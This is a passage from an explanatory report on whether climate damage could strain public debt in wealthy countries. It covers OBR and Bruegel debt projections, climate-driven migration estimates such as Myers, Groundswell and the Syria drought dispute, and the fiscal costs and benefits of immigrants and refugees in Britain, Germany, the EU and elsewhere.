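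The OBR's 2026 projections, in which debt reaches about 300 percent of GDP, do not include climate damage. The OBR mentions it only as one reason why productivity might grow more slowly than expected. The projections do include the transition away from fossil fuels, with public investment averaging 0.3 percent of GDP a year until 2050 and emissions-related taxes falling from 1.6 to 0.5 percent of GDP. A new tax on electric cars replaces about a quarter of the lost fuel duty.

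The OBR points to its lower-productivity scenario as a guide to what such damage could do. But GDP in that scenario is about 35 percent lower by 2075–76, more than four times the loss in its 2025 climate estimate. The scenario shows how sensitive the debt is to growth, but reading it as a climate forecast would greatly exaggerate the effect of climate change. Readers also can't add the 56 points from the 2025 report to the new total, because the two reports start from different projections of population, spending and growth.

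### A stress test of governments

*Sovereigns on thinning ice* (Calcaterra, Consiglio and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind Bruegel's warning about debt crises, uses older damage functions, so the retraction doesn't affect it. It combines two models. A climate-economy model projects each country's growth as the world warms. A debt model takes that growth, adds random variation based on past swings in growth, budgets and interest rates, and projects many possible paths for the debt ratio to 2100. At each step, the simulated government chooses between short and long loans to keep interest costs low without having to refinance too much at once. Its interest rate rises with its debt ratio, so the model includes the loop between debt and interest.

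The researchers ran the model on two standard pathways. SSP2 with RCP4.5 continues past social and economic trends and leads to about 2.4°C of warming by 2100. SSP3 with RCP7.0 assumes rivalry between states and leads to about 3.4°C. For each pathway, they used Kalkuhl and Wenz's function to estimate low damages and Burke's to estimate high damages.

Bruegel's estimates of the extra costs range from 0.25 percent of GDP in its mild case, which combines low damages with the milder warming pathway, to as much as 3 percent in its severe case, which combines high damages with the hotter pathway. Most of the effect comes after 2050. The countries with the worst damage would need primary surpluses of up to 4 percent of GDP to stabilize their debt. A government with a primary deficit of about 2 percent, like that of the United States, would have to improve its budget balance by about 6 percent of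 GDP to reach a 4 percent surplus.

Calcaterra and colleagues judged surpluses above 3 percent infeasible, based on a historical study by Barry Eichengreen and Ugo Panizza. That study found that governments had managed surpluses averaging 3 percent for up to five years. The limit is reasonable, but Belgium's long run of large surpluses shows that it is not absolute. Climate damage would be harder to handle in one respect, because governments would have to maintain the surplus for as long as the damage continued.

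Among the wealthy countries, Finland and Italy were the two exceptions whose debt did not keep rising under high damages. Finland's result makes sense because it is far colder than the 13°C at which growth peaks in Burke's function. Italy's is more surprising, since the country is warm and already owes so much. But the model starts every country with the primary balance that would have stabilized its debt without climate damage. Calcaterra and colleagues chose this starting point to separate the effect of climate from existing budget problems, so Italy's result is little evidence that the country would be safe with its actual budget.

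In the model, adaptation reduces the damage to growth. The investment breaks even for the public budget when the government pays about a third of the cost and private owners pay the rest, so it is justified even on narrow fiscal grounds. But adaptation doesn't fully restore debt sustainability in badly affected countries that already owe a great deal. The model also suggests that, even with limited damage, governments could not both maintain public spending at its present level and keep their debt sustainable.

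The OBR and Calcaterra and colleagues cover different channels, so neither gives a complete total:

| Channel | OBR, 2025 | Calcaterra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Included | Included |
| Disaster spending | Floods and heatwaves | Left out |
| Adaptation | Left out | Tested separately |
| Rescue of insurers and banks | Left out | Left out |
| Lost fuel taxes | Included | Left out |
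| Interest rates that rise with debt | Left out | Included |

The gaps mostly make both estimates too low. The largest missing cost could be a bank rescue. Ireland's government debt rose from about 25 percent of GDP in 2007 to about 120 percent in 2012, largely because of its banking crisis. But that crisis began with a property crash far worse than any damage insurers have caused so far by withdrawing coverage.

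### Credit ratings and interest

In *Rising Temperatures, Falling Ratings*, Patrycja Klusak and colleagues (2023) studied how climate change could affect the interest governments pay, through their credit ratings. They trained a machine-learning model to reproduce S&P's credit ratings for governments from a few economic figures, then gave it the figures each country might have in a warmer world. With high emissions, 59 of 109 countries would lose an average of about two thirds of a notch (one notch is a single step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−) by 2030, and 81 would lose an average of about two notches by 2100. If the world keeps warming below 2°C, the effect would almost disappear.

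The downgrades would add an estimated $135 billion to $203 billion a year to governments' interest payments in the high-emissions case. Spread across today's world public debt of about $100 trillion, that would raise the average interest rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. The increase is modest compared with the rise of more than a percentage point in the G7's borrowing rate during 2026.

A lower rating doesn't mean a government can't pay, as Calcaterra and colleagues point out. A country that drops from AAA to AA can still borrow easily. The evidence that climate already raises borrowing costs comes mainly from poorer and more exposed countries. Moody's cited deficits and interest costs when it removed the United States' last top rating in May 2025, and Fitch cited debt and political deadlock when it downgraded France that September.

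A model trained on past ratings could fail to predict a sudden change, though. Rating agencies were slow to see the danger in American mortgages before 2008, and they could be slow again. If lenders suddenly decided that a coastal or very hot country was a bad risk, the interest rate on its debt could jump long before the gradual damage projected by these models occurred.

### Jamaica and the size of a country

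In a small country, a single storm can cause as much economic damage as these models project over half a century. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with winds of about 185 miles per hour. The damage and lost output came to about $12.2 billion, or 57 percent of the country's annual GDP. An earlier estimate of 41 percent, which is also cited, counted only physical damage.

Jamaica had prepared unusually well. It had reduced its public debt from more than 140 percent of GDP in 2013 to less than 70 percent and bought protection against hurricanes. A catastrophe bond, which pays the government if a storm is strong enough, paid out its full $150 million, and a Caribbean insurance pool paid about $92 million. Together, these payouts covered about 2 percent of the storm's cost. The government suspended its limits on borrowing, and international lenders put together a package of up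 to $6.7 billion over three years. If a government in this position borrowed to cover even half of the damage, its debt-to-GDP ratio would rise by about 28 percentage points.

Disasters in large wealthy countries cost more money but a far smaller share of the economy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, roughly 1 percent of American GDP. The 2021 floods cost Germany about €33 billion, or 0.9 percent. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost about $53 billion, less than 0.2 percent of American GDP, according to the reinsurer Munich Re. If the United States lost as large a share of its GDP as Jamaica lost to Hurricane Melissa, the damage would be about $17 trillion, more than 50 times the worldwide cost of natural catastrophes in 2024.

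Geography explains most of the contrast. One hurricane can cover most of Jamaica, but no storm can hit Florida, Illinois and California together, and taxpayers in the undamaged states pay for the repairs. Wealth helps too, because richer countries have stronger buildings, more insurance and cheaper credit.

Small wealthy countries are more exposed, but they can spread the cost abroad. The Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 caused damage worth about a fifth of New Zealand's annual GDP. Foreign reinsurers paid for much of it, and the government's net debt peaked at only about 26 percent of GDP. Earthquakes don't become more frequent as the world warms, so reinsurers had no reason to withdraw permanently. A small country hit by repeated climate disasters might have to pay much more for the same cover after the first one.

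For a large wealthy state, repeated disasters are also a greater danger than any single one. If a disaster on the scale of Katrina, costing 1 percent of GDP, struck such a country every year and the government paid half the cost, the primary deficit would rise by 0.5 percent of GDP, as in the worked example. Over 30 years, that would add about 17 percentage points to the country's debt ratio, less than a single disaster could have added to Jamaica's.

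## Whether climate change drives migration to wealthy countries

Most people who leave home because of a flood, a drought or failing harvests stay in their own country, and most of those who cross a border go to a nearby country that isn't rich. Link 5 of the chain, in which climate damage in poorer countries sends many more people to wealthy ones, is therefore much weaker than popular forecasts suggest. Some researchers find effects on migration to Europe and the United States, but most are small. A large effect would probably have to come through war.

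### Where the large numbers come from

Most warnings of mass climate migration go back to Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford, who predicted in 1993 that there would be 150 million "environmental refugees" by 2050. According to *Unpacking Sanders’ ‘Climate Refugee’ Statistic* (2019), he counted the people likely to be living in places at risk from rising seas, in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Egypt and China, and added 50 million for food shortages. He raised the total to 200 million in 1995 and to 250 million in 2007, without a new method. Robert McLeman, a Canadian researcher who admitted that he might be exaggerating a little, told the magazine Geographical that Myers often worked "on the back of an envelope". The 200 million figure in Knight's scenario comes from the Stern Review, which repeated Myers's estimate.

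Myers counted people at risk, most of whom don't leave. People who face floods can build embankments, raise their houses, change their crops or move a few miles. By his method, even the low-lying Netherlands would be a major source of climate migrants. Myers conceded that his estimate required "heroic extrapolations", but said it was better to be "roughly right than precisely wrong".

Myers expected 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, and the UN Environment Programme repeated the warning in 2005 with a map of the places they would leave, according to the International Migration Institute's *Climate refugees*. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* reports that the forecast failed and that the agency took the map off its website. Critics pointed out that the population had grown in several of the places on the map, but this is weak evidence against the forecast on its own, because births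 can outnumber departures. The forecast was also hard to test, because people usually move for several reasons at once and nobody had said who would count as an environmental refugee.

Later totals are larger but not always better. In 2007 the charity Christian Aid predicted that at least 1 billion people would be displaced by 2050, but about 700 million of them by human rights abuses or development projects. In 2020 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank based in Sydney, warned that 1.2 billion people were at risk of displacement by 2050. That is roughly the whole population of 31 countries that the institute judged to face serious ecological threats without the means to cope, so it would be a migration forecast only if everyone in those countries left.

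The World Bank's *Groundswell* reports use a much better method. Researchers divided each region into squares about 14 kilometers across and modeled how people would move between them as crop yields, water supplies and sea level changed. They ran the model with and without climate change and counted the difference as climate migration. The 2018 report covered three regions and projected about 143 million migrants by 2050 in its worst case. The 2021 update covered six regions and projected 44 million to 216 million, depending on emissions and on how evenly countries develop. These figures include only people who move within their own country.

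| Estimate for 2050 | What it counts | Moves to wealthy countries |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, 200 million | People living in threatened places | Not separated |
| Christian Aid, 1 billion | People displaced for any reason, 300 million of them by the environment | Not separated |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 1.2 billion | Residents of 31 vulnerable countries | Not separated |
| *Groundswell*, up to 216 million | Modeled moves within countries | Left out |

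The UN's migration agency doesn't endorse any of the global estimates of climate migrants, which range from 25 million to 1 billion. A 2011 report for the British government called such totals "methodologically unsound" and warned that they draw attention away from people who are too poor to leave. *Climate Migration Is about People, Not Numbers* argues that a focus on numbers narrows the range of responses governments consider. A wealthy state still needs to know roughly how many people might arrive in order to plan its budget, but it can't work that out from a global total without knowing what share of migrants would travel that far.

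### How far displaced people go

At the end of 2024 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, counted about 123 million people whom persecution, war or violence had forced from their homes. About 60 percent were in their own country. Of the 43 million refugees, about two thirds lived in a country next to their own, and low- and middle-income countries hosted 73 percent. Wealthy countries therefore hosted about 12 million refugees, or a tenth of all displaced people, and many of these refugees were Ukrainians. Wealthy countries also had many of the 8 million people waiting for a decision on asylum.

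Disasters cause more moves than wars do, but most of these moves are short. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre counted 45.8 million displacements within countries due to disasters in 2024. Nearly a quarter were in the United States, mainly evacuations before hurricanes. At the end of the year, only about 10 million people worldwide were still living away from home because of a disaster. No agency keeps a global count of people who cross a border for that reason.

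Pakistan's climate disasters have led to permanent settlement in Karachi "rather than mass cross-border migration", according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Migration*. The floods of 2022 displaced about 8 million people, and Pakistan's large emigrant communities in Britain and the Gulf should have made it easier to move abroad.

*‘No Escape’ for refugees on the frontlines of the climate crisis* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that three in four refugees, or nearly 90 million people, live in countries with high to severe exposure to climate hazards. Ninety million is about twice the number of refugees in the world, so the figure must include people displaced inside their own countries. It also covers where displaced people live now, not why they fled. A Sudanese family that escaped the war in Darfur and now endures drought in Chad is counted. The same UNHCR report does give direct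 evidence of displacement by weather. Floods are expected to force 3 million people in East Africa from their homes by the end of 2026, though few of them are likely to reach Europe.

### More reason to leave, less money to go

As Knight noted, climate damage gives people more reason to leave but less money for the journey. Suppose moving abroad costs $4,000, nobody can borrow, and a family can save at most one year's income. If heat cuts farm incomes by 20 percent, a farming family that earned $10,000 a year now earns $8,000. It can still pay for the journey and has $2,000 more to gain from it. A family that earned $4,500 now earns $3,600 and can no longer go.

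Cattaneo and Peri (2015), in *The Migration Response to Increasing Temperatures*, built a model on this reasoning and tested it on 116 countries between 1960 and 2000. They used ten-yearly census counts of people living abroad to compare countries that had warmed by different amounts. Warming of 1°C raised emigration from middle-income countries by about 20 percent, from 4.2 to 5 percent of the population per decade. It reduced emigration from the poorest countries, those with incomes below about $1,500 per person in 1990. Movement from the countryside to cities followed the same pattern.

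Cattaneo and Peri calculate that 1°C of warming reduces emigration from poor countries by 80 percent, which is probably too high. They estimated that emigration drops by 16 percent for each 1 percent rise in temperature, treated 1°C as a 5 percent rise, and multiplied 16 by 5. But each further drop applies to a smaller number of emigrants, so the total fall should be a little more than half. In one of their checks, the effect in poor countries was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

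Cattaneo and Peri found that warming increased emigration from middle-income countries only to destinations outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and mainly to places within 1,000 kilometers of home. They also found that emigration from poor countries fell for rich and poor destinations alike, and they conclude that warming may have reduced total migration to the OECD.

Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey (2022) project the same mechanism to 2100 in *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility*. They added migration and income differences within regions to a climate-economy model, and compared results with and without climate damage. In the model, climate damage reduces emigration by the poorest fifth of people by more than 10 percent under moderate warming, and by up to 35 percent in the worst cases.

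These percentages apply to very few people, because the poorest fifth rarely emigrate. In the more pessimistic scenario, *Climate change will make it harder for world's poorest to migrate* (Wu, 2022) projects that climate damage would mean about 40,000 fewer emigrants from sub-Saharan Africa over the whole last decade of the century. This would be serious for the people trapped but would barely change arrivals in Europe. In the model, however, catastrophic damage increases migration from parts of Asia and Central America, because richer regions become relatively more attractive.

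Reviews that combine many studies find a small effect overall. Hoffmann, Dimitrova and colleagues put 1,803 estimates from 30 studies on a common scale in *A Meta-Analysis of Country-Level Studies on Environmental Change and Migration*. On average, an environmental change of one standard deviation (a typical swing from the norm) raised migration by 0.021 standard deviations. If a country's emigration usually varies by 10,000 people from year to year, an unusually hot year would add about 210. The effect was strongest for moves to low- and middle-income countries and for people from countries that depend on farming. It was much weaker in samples of poor countries, perhaps because many people there can't afford to leave.

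Published estimates of how much environmental damage increases migration may be too high on average. Zhou and Chi (2024), in *How do environmental stressors influence migration?*, collected 3,380 estimates from 128 studies and found signs that researchers and journals more often publish results that show an increase. They also found a small overall effect, and more movement within countries than between them. But the collapse scenarios depend on rare disasters that empty a region, and an average across many ordinary dry years is weak evidence about those.

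### Studies that find effects on wealthy countries

Anouch Missirian and Wolfram Schlenker provide the best-known evidence for link 5. In *Asylum Applications Respond To Temperature Fluctuations* (2017), they compared asylum applications to the European Union from 103 countries between 2000 and 2014 with the weather in each country, measuring temperature over farmland during the growing season. Applications were lowest when that temperature averaged about 20°C, which suits most crops, and rose when it was hotter or colder. A hot year therefore brought more applications from hot countries such as Iraq and Pakistan and fewer from cooler ones such as Serbia, according to State of the Planet (2017), Columbia University's climate news site.

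They then applied this pattern to a warmer world, holding everything else constant:

| Pathway | Extra applications a year by 2100 | Increase over the 2000–2014 average of 351,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RCP4.5 | 98,000 | 28 percent |
| RCP8.5 | 660,000 | 188 percent |

The first row is closer to present policies, and its 98,000 people equal about 0.02 percent of the EU's population. Even the increase in the second row would bring the total to only about a million a year. The EU received more than that in 2015, 2016 and 2023, and it came under severe political strain but did not collapse.

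In *Future Warming Could Worsen Europe's Refugee Crisis* (Greshko, 2017), Jan Selby, a political scientist at the University of Sussex, said the pattern was a coincidence, because temperatures, wars and refugee numbers had all risen since 2000. Missirian and Schlenker had a good answer, because they had allowed for shocks that hit every country in the same year, and whether a particular country has a hot summer is close to random. Their projection is harder to defend than their finding about the past, because farmers can't change crops in the middle of one bad summer but can over 80 years. Missirian herself said that the true effect "could go either way".

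Their finding and Cattaneo and Peri's may both be right, although the two also seem to conflict. Asylum seekers are a small share of all migrants, and applications can rise in a single year without a lasting increase in the number of people who settle in rich countries. Cattaneo and Peri also cite Ruohong Cai and colleagues, who used yearly data on migration to 42 mostly rich countries and found that 1°C of warming raised that migration by nearly 5 percent.

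Evidence from the Americas is mixed. In 2010 Shuaizhang Feng, Alan Krueger and Michael Oppenheimer linked poor harvests in Mexico to emigration to the United States, and projected that climate change could push 1.4 to 6.7 million adults to leave by 2080. Maximilian Auffhammer and Jeffrey Vincent (2012) reanalyzed the data, and the effect disappeared once they controlled for more of the other changes. Storms have a clearer effect. Parag Mahajan and Dean Yang (2020) found that hurricanes increased immigration to the United States, mainly from countries that already had many emigrants there, which supports Knight's point about help from earlier emigrants. Relatives can pay for the journey, and those who are citizens can sponsor a visa.

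Climate change could also raise asylum applications by causing wars. Abel, Brottrager and colleagues tested this in *Climate, conflict and forced migration*, using data on asylum seekers between 157 countries from 2006 to 2015. They estimated whether drought made armed conflict more likely, whether conflict led anyone to seek asylum in a given country, and how many people did. Conflict roughly doubled the number of applications. Drought made conflict more likely in 2010 to 2012, but not in 2006 to 2010 as a whole.

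That result depends heavily on the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. When Abel and colleagues left out western Asia and northern Africa, the effect of drought was no longer significant. The effect also disappeared when they counted only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, instead of at least one. A war as large as Syria's is counted under either threshold, so the effect must have come largely from much smaller conflicts. Although the study is good evidence that war produces asylum seekers, it only weakly supports the idea that drought causes wars large enough to send a million people to Europe.

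### The dispute over Syria

Writers who connect climate change with migration to Europe most often use Syria as their example. In a 2015 paper, Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that greenhouse gases had made a drought as severe as Syria's more than twice as likely, that the drought drove as many as 1.5 million people from their farms to the cities, and that crowding and unemployment there contributed to the uprising of 2011. Kelley described the drought to VICE News as "a natural drought that was made much worse by climate change". Other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,600 times, according to *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, a bibliography from Lund University.

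Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, checked each step. They agree that northeastern Syria had a severe drought. Deir ez-Zor received 12 percent of its usual winter rain in 2007–08. But over the three years of the drought, most of western Syria, including Damascus, Aleppo and Homs, had more rain than usual, and Dara'a, the town where the uprising began, had near-average rain. They also found no steady drying trend in the northeast, only large swings and one unusually dry decade. Some later research supports Kelley on the regional trend, so that question is still open.

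Their criticism of the migration figure is stronger. The 1.5 million figure came from one short news report quoting a Syrian official, and probably referred to everyone the drought affected. The UN and the Syrian government estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had moved. At the family sizes implied by the UN's figures, that is very roughly 200,000 to 500,000 people. Some would have moved anyway, because people had been leaving the northeast for years. The government also cut fuel subsidies in May 2008, which more than quadrupled the price of fuel overnight, and cut fertilizer subsidies a year later. Most wheat in the northeast grew on irrigated land, where farmers needed fuel to pump water.

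The last step, from migration to war, has the least evidence. Syria's population was already growing by up to 3 percent a year, and about 1.5 million refugees had arrived from Iraq. Migration because of the drought was small by comparison. Selby and colleagues point out that Kelley's team relied on journalism and other secondary sources for this step and didn't cite research on the causes of the war.

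Selby and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out drought as a factor. The worst drought year coincided with the first subsidy cut, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The drought probably drove many people off their farms, but there is little evidence that those people helped start the war. Recent returns also suggest that war was the main cause of the exodus. Nearly four million people have recently gone back to Syria, according to Global Issues, although its groundwater is declining and floods along the Euphrates displaced thousands again in May 2026.

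### Whether past evidence holds at 3°C

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a world that had warmed by about 1°C or less, so it is a limited guide to 3°C. The best argument for expecting much more migration to wealthy countries is that fewer people will be too poor to leave. Emigration usually rises with income until a country reaches roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per person, according to research that Cattaneo and Peri cite. Many countries that were below that range in 1990 have since entered or passed it, and their emigrant communities have grown. Heat that once made a family too poor to move could in future push it to leave. Rising seas also differ from drought because the land they cover is lost permanently. Past averages also don't include several major harvests failing in the same year.

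The best counterargument is that the people heat harms most will still be the least able to travel far. Severe damage could keep countries poor, as in Benveniste and colleagues' projections. Where incomes grow, fewer people will depend on farming, and heatwaves will reduce their earnings less. Cities in the same country will remain the cheapest places to move to. Pakistan's floods were as severe as many imagined disasters, yet most of the people they displaced stayed in the country.

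The effect on wealthy countries depends heavily on the share of climate migrants who go abroad, which nobody has measured. *Groundswell*'s highest estimate is that 216 million people will move within their own countries by 2050. As a rough calculation, if another 5 percent of that number moved to wealthy countries over 30 years, arrivals would rise by about 360,000 a year, which is less than 6 percent of the roughly 6.5 million permanent immigrants OECD countries took in during 2023. If the share were 20 percent, arrivals would rise by about 1.4 million a year, or 22 percent. That higher share is hard to justify given the finding that warming raised emigration only to countries outside the OECD.

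War could increase migration to wealthy countries much faster than gradual warming. More than 6 million people fled Syria after 2011, and over a million sought asylum in Europe within a few years. If drought helped cause the collapse of a larger state near Europe or the United States, and its people had some savings and relatives abroad, arrivals could exceed even Missirian and Schlenker's highest projection. Any scenario that relies on this should include an explanation of why the state would collapse, because past droughts have rarely been enough to cause this.

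## What immigration does to public finances

By her second year in Britain, a 25-year-old immigrant who earns the average wage has usually paid more in tax than she has cost the state. A refugee family that spends years out of work costs the state money throughout those years. Whether mass immigration costs the receiving government more than it brings in (link 6 of the chain) therefore depends on who arrives and how soon they find work, as well as how many come.

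### How economists do the sum

Economists add up the taxes that migrants pay and subtract the cost of the services and benefits they use. A one-year estimate does this for the migrants living in a country in a given year. It uses real data but flatters young arrivals, who are rarely ill and draw no pension. A lifetime estimate follows a group of migrants until they leave or die. The Migration Advisory Committee's *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration* (2025), by the British government's advisers on the subject, uses this formula:

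lifetime value = sum over all years of (taxes − spending) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years since arrival, and *r* is a discount rate that makes later sums count for less. At the committee's rate of 3 percent after inflation, a £10,000 hospital bill 40 years from now counts as about £3,100.

Estimating a migrant's lifetime effect on public finances requires guesses about wages, taxes and pensions decades ahead, and about who will still be in the country. Of the people who received a British visa or claimed asylum in 2019, 57 percent had no right to be there five years later, according to *How does the Office for Budget Responsibility incorporate migration into its forecasts*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London. Migrants who leave before old age usually benefit the budget most.

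Whether immigrants are a net gain or a net cost to public finances can depend on the period covered. The committee estimated that people who came to Britain as spouses in 2022–23 would each bring in £35,000 over two decades but cost £109,000 over a lifetime, as Mahtani pointed out in the *Spectator*.

Children also affect the estimates a great deal. A one-year estimate that includes migrants' children counts the cost of their schooling but not the taxes they will pay as adults. *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration in the UK* (Vargas-Silva, Sumption and Brindle, 2026) cites a 2018 calculation by the consultancy Oxford Economics that a single 20-year-old in Britain broke even at earnings of just over £10,000 a year, while a couple with two children needed about £45,000.

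Economists also disagree about whether to assign migrants a share of fixed costs such as defense. Many don't, because an extra resident doesn't require an extra warship. The committee points out, however, that governments often set defense spending as a share of GDP, which migrants increase. In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that immigrants and their dependents accounted for about 22 percent of all government deficits in 2013 if everyone shared fixed costs equally, but less than 4 percent if immigrants added nothing to those costs.

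A negative result for migrants also doesn't show that they cost more than other residents. When a government runs a deficit, the average resident receives more than they pay in. Oxford Economics found that people born in Britain cost a net £41 billion in 2016–17, and migrants about £4 billion.

### Three migrants in Britain

The OBR has published profiles of three migrants, on low, average and high wages, who each arrive at 25 without dependents. According to the OBR's *Supplementary forecast information release* (2025), the low-wage migrant earns half the British average and pays 22 percent of the average tax. The high-wage migrant earns 30 percent more than average and pays 144 percent of the average tax.

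A rough estimate of migrants' effect on public finances in their first few years compares the tax they pay with the cost of the public services they need. An average adult pays about £19,500 a year in tax, according to *The impact of migration on the fiscal forecast* by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR also estimated that an extra 200,000 migrants a year for five years, a million people in total, would need £6.1 billion a year of extra public services by the end of that period, or £6,100 each. Most migrants can't claim benefits in their first five years.

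| | Low wage | Average wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per year | £4,300 | £19,500 | £28,100 |
| Public services per year | £6,100 | £6,100 | £6,100 |
| Balance per year | −£1,800 | +£13,400 | +£22,000 |
| Balance after five years, with one-off items | −£17,000 | +£60,000 | +£102,000 |

Each migrant pays a one-off £12,500 in visa fees and health charges, and the state would have to make a one-off investment of £20,000 to keep the same amount of public buildings and equipment per person.

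The low-wage result is uncertain because it depends on how progressive the tax system is. The OBR got its 22 percent by assuming that someone on half the average wage faces 44 percent of the average tax rate. It took that ratio from income tax and National Insurance, which raise just over 40 percent of revenue, and applied it to every tax. But the OBR acknowledges that the tax system as a whole is less progressive than income tax. If the low-wage migrant paid all other taxes in proportion to earnings, their total tax would be about £7,500 a year, and the annual loss of £1,800 would become a gain of £1,400.

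The gap between the three widens over a lifetime. According to the OBR, the high-wage migrant would still be a net gain to the budget at the age of 100, while the low-wage migrant becomes worse for the budget than the average British resident in their early forties. In *Low skilled immigration costing UK taxpayers more than £150,000 EACH finds watchdog*, Walters (2024) reported that a low-wage migrant costs £151,000 by retirement. That figure is still widely quoted, but it came from a chart that the OBR corrected two months later.

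### Why national estimates disagree

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about how the same migrants affect public finances. The economists Christian Dustmann and Tommaso Frattini estimated that migrants who came to Britain after 2000 had contributed a net £25 billion by 2011. Robert Rowthorn, a Cambridge economist, estimated a loss of £30 billion. One dispute was over company taxes, which Dustmann and Frattini divided equally among all adults. The campaign group Migration Watch objected that recent arrivals own few shares. The gap between the two estimates is only about a third of 1 percent of GDP a year. Vargas-Silva and colleagues report that every study of Britain's whole migrant population before Brexit found an effect of less than 1 percent of GDP in either direction.

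Denmark's finance ministry found a larger cost. It estimated that in 2018 immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants cost a net 31 billion kroner, or 1.4 percent of GDP, while those from Western countries brought in 7 billion. Denmark has generous benefits, and many of its non-Western immigrants came as refugees or to join relatives. Many of the descendants were still at school, so the one-year estimate includes the cost of their education but none of their future taxes.

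Lifetime estimates show most clearly how much the reason for migrating matters:

| Average lifetime contribution | Work | Family | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022–23 arrivals | +£689,000 (skilled workers); +£54,000 (health and care workers) | −£109,000 (partners of British citizens) | Not yet estimated |
| Australia | +A$198,000 | −A$126,000 | −A$400,000 |
| Netherlands | +€125,000 | −€275,000 | −€475,000 |

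Even among skilled migrant workers in Britain outside health and care, the top 30 percent of earners account for 72 percent of the fiscal gain. The average Australian resident costs the government a net A$85,000.

The Dutch row is the most disputed. Jan van de Beek and colleagues (2021) estimated from records on all 17 million Dutch residents that immigration had a net cost of about €17 billion a year between 1995 and 2019. The research foundation of Forum for Democracy, an anti-immigration party, commissioned the study, which is a reason to check its assumptions but not to dismiss it. The method behind the lifetime figures is a more important weakness. It projects decades of earnings from the record of earlier arrivals, so the figures will be too pessimistic if later arrivals or their children do better. The ranking of the groups is more credible than the Dutch totals because, as the Migration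 Advisory Committee notes, the order is the same in Australia.

In the United States, the recent surge in immigration is projected to help the federal budget, but it has cost state and local governments money. From 2021, many more people than usual entered the country, a large share of them without permanent legal status. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2024 that this surge would reduce federal deficits by $0.9 trillion between 2024 and 2034 (CBO, *Immigration*). The migrants pay federal taxes, but many can't claim federal benefits, and few will retire within that period. State and local governments, which pay for schools and emergency shelter, lost about $9 billion in 2023. The projected federal gain averages about $80 billion a year, but it didn't directly help New York City, which had to house tens of thousands of new arrivals.

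The National Academies also estimated that, under one set of assumptions that left out fixed costs, a typical recent immigrant and their descendants would contribute a net $259,000 over 75 years. Immigrants who hadn't finished high school were a net cost.

### Refugees in Germany and Ukrainians in the EU

Collapse scenarios depend on forced migrants, who are a harder test for public finances than labor migrants because the state doesn't select them for their skills. Asylum seekers often can't work while they wait for a decision. Earlier research reviewed in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time in the Danish asylum system* found that their employment and wages start well below those of other migrants and then catch up.

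*Macroeconomic Evidence Suggests that Asylum Seekers are Not a “Burden” for Western European Countries* (d'Albis, Boubtane and Coulibaly, 2018) provides the most optimistic evidence. It estimates how public spending, taxes, incomes and unemployment changed after more asylum seekers arrived in 15 countries between 1985 and 2015. Public spending rose, but tax receipts net of benefits rose by more. The Dutch and Danish results seem to contradict this, but those accounting studies leave out the indirect effects of public spending. For example, money that a government spends on housing refugees becomes income for local builders and shopkeepers, who pay tax on it.

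The study is weaker evidence about a sudden mass arrival, because most of the inflows it covers were small compared with the population and its data end in 2015, the year more than a million people came. CNRS News, which interviewed d'Albis, reports that the team left out Greece for lack of tax data. The omission matters for link 6 because Greece was both the main landing point in 2015 and the wealthy country with the worst debt crisis.

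About 1.2 million asylum seekers arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, equal to about 1.4 percent of the population. The federal government spent roughly €22 billion on refugee policy in 2016, or 0.7 percent of GDP, though about a third of this went on aid abroad meant to reduce the number of people fleeing. States and cities also had costs. Fewer than one in ten refugees had a job in their first year. By 2024, according to Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), 64 percent of the working-age refugees who had come in 2015 were employed, compared with 70 percent of the whole population. Among these refugees, 76 percent of the men had jobs, a higher rate than for men in Germany overall, but only 35 percent of the women did. Refugees' full-time wages were still about 30 percent below the national median, which limits the tax they pay.

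Germany's debt ratio nevertheless fell from about 71 percent in 2015 to about 60 percent in 2019. Strong growth and low interest rates explain the fall, so it doesn't prove that the refugees paid for themselves. But it shows that a rich country with a healthy budget could take in refugees equal to more than 1 percent of its population in two years without coming near a debt crisis. *Economic and labour market impacts of migration in Austria* describes the effect of the 2015 arrivals on Austria's economy as modest.

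Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced a larger and faster inflow. Within a year, about 4 million Ukrainians had temporary protection in the EU, equal to nearly 1 percent of the EU's population. The OECD estimated the first-year cost at about €27 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of the EU's GDP. But Poland's share was about €8 billion, or 1.3 percent of Polish GDP.

Ukrainian refugees could work immediately, but how quickly they did varied widely by country. In Poland about two thirds of those of working age had jobs by 2024. In Germany, which paid higher benefits and put many through language courses first, the share was only about a third in early 2025. The Czech Republic took in more Ukrainians per resident than almost any other EU country, and its labor ministry reported that from late 2023 they were paying more in taxes than the state spent supporting them. Many of the adults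 were well-educated women, and few of the refugees were old, so a different group might take longer.

### The cost of too few migrants

Too little immigration can also harm public finances in aging countries. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that deaths in the United States will exceed births from 2030, and that all population growth will then come from immigration. The government's recent measures to restrict immigration have already raised the CBO's projection of federal deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $0.5 trillion.

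With zero net migration, Britain's population would fall from 68 million in 2022 to 57 million in 2074, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2024). With the migration the OBR then expected, it would rise to 82 million. In an older OBR projection, which NIESR's *Migration and the public finances in the long run* discusses, zero net migration would increase the annual deficit by more than 2 percent of GDP by the middle of the century.

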